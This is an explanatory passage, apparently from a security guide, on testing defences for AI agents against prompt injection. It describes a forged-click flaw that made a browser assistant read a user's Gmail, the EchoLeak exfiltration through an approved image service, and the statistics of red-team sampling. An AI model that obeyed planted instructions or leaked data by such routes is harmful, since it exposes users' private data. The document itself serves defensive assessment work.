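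Some flaws in agents are ordinary software flaws. Constantin describes one that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome. The extension waited for a click before it ran any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that the click came from the user. Another extension could forge the click in six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, so the developer can fix the flaw by checking that mark. A tester can then send the forged click again and check that no task runs.

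Nobody can fix a model's response to a planted sentence this way. The developer instead collects examples, trains the model further and measures the result.

| | Patch to a program | Further training of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Lines of code that a reviewer can read | Billions of numbers that no reviewer can interpret one by one |
| What it fixes | The flaw, for every input that reaches those lines | The model's usual response to attacks like those in training |
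| What may return | The same flaw, if a later edit undoes the repair | Any old weakness, even if nobody meant to change it |
| How to check | Run the saved test once on each new version | Run many attacks many times on each new version |

Suppose a planted sentence worked half the time before a defence was added. To be 95% confident that it now works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs without the attack succeeding. Those runs cover only one wording, in one setting, on one version of the model. A tester can check a software patch against a given input with a single run if the program always handles that input the same way.

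Microsoft had to patch one Mark of the Web bypass after another because each patch fixed only one flaw. Those patches did not undo each other, but a new model can be worse at resisting attacks than the old one. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had adjusted how GPT-6.2 refuses high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injection, but developers address both partly through training.

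More training data does not guarantee improvement either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A red team, the people or programs that attack a system for its owner, may collect thousands of successes that are really one attack repeated. A team that rewards variety will learn more from 50 different attacks than from 5,000 versions of one. This is another difference from fuzzing, where software can group crashes by the line of code that failed, because injections have no such line in common.

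Retraining has still helped. On the same test with 15 attempts, the rate for Opus 5 was less than half that for Opus 4.8.

### What to read and what to sample

Most of the defences in earlier sections have a part that ordinary code enforces and a part that depends on a model. An assessor can determine whether the first part holds by reading the code, but needs repeated trials to learn anything about the second.

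| Defence | Check by reading the code | Check by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping what the agent writes into a web page | Whether every output passes through the function | Nothing |
| Markers around untrusted text | Whether the markers are random, and whether the software removes copies from the text | Whether the model ignores instructions inside them |
| Injection classifier | Whether any input can bypass it | How many attacks it misses, and how much honest text it blocks |
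| FIDES, CaMeL, SPIDES | How labels combine, and which actions the rules refuse | How many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, and any labels that a model assigned |
| SOPGuard | Whether it compares origins before the agent types | Whether the model names its sources correctly |
| CELLMATE | Whether it refuses listed actions outside the policy | Whether the model chose the right policy |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Whether every action goes to the second model | How often that model allows a harmful action |

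Outsiders can rarely read a vendor's code, but they can test a fixed rule by replacing the model with a script that attempts the forbidden action. They then don't have to search for wording that tricks the model. CELLMATE used this method, and SPIDES assumed much the same worst case. If the script cannot make a forbidden payment, no wording can make the model do it through that route. A single successful attempt proves that the rule has a hole.

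A defence can also fail when its rule is enforced exactly as written. In the EchoLeak attack, Microsoft's software enforced its list of approved image sites, but the data left through a service on that list. The assessor therefore has to check the list as well as the code that applies it.

For the parts that need sampling, the buyer should ask the vendor how many attempts each attacker had and whether the attackers knew how the defence worked. The buyer should also ask whether the test used the same tools and kind of task as the buyer's agent, whether the rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios, and which version of the model the vendor tested. Many operators reach their model through a vendor's servers, and the vendor can replace it without any change to the operator's code, so the buyer should repeat at least a small test whenever the version changes.
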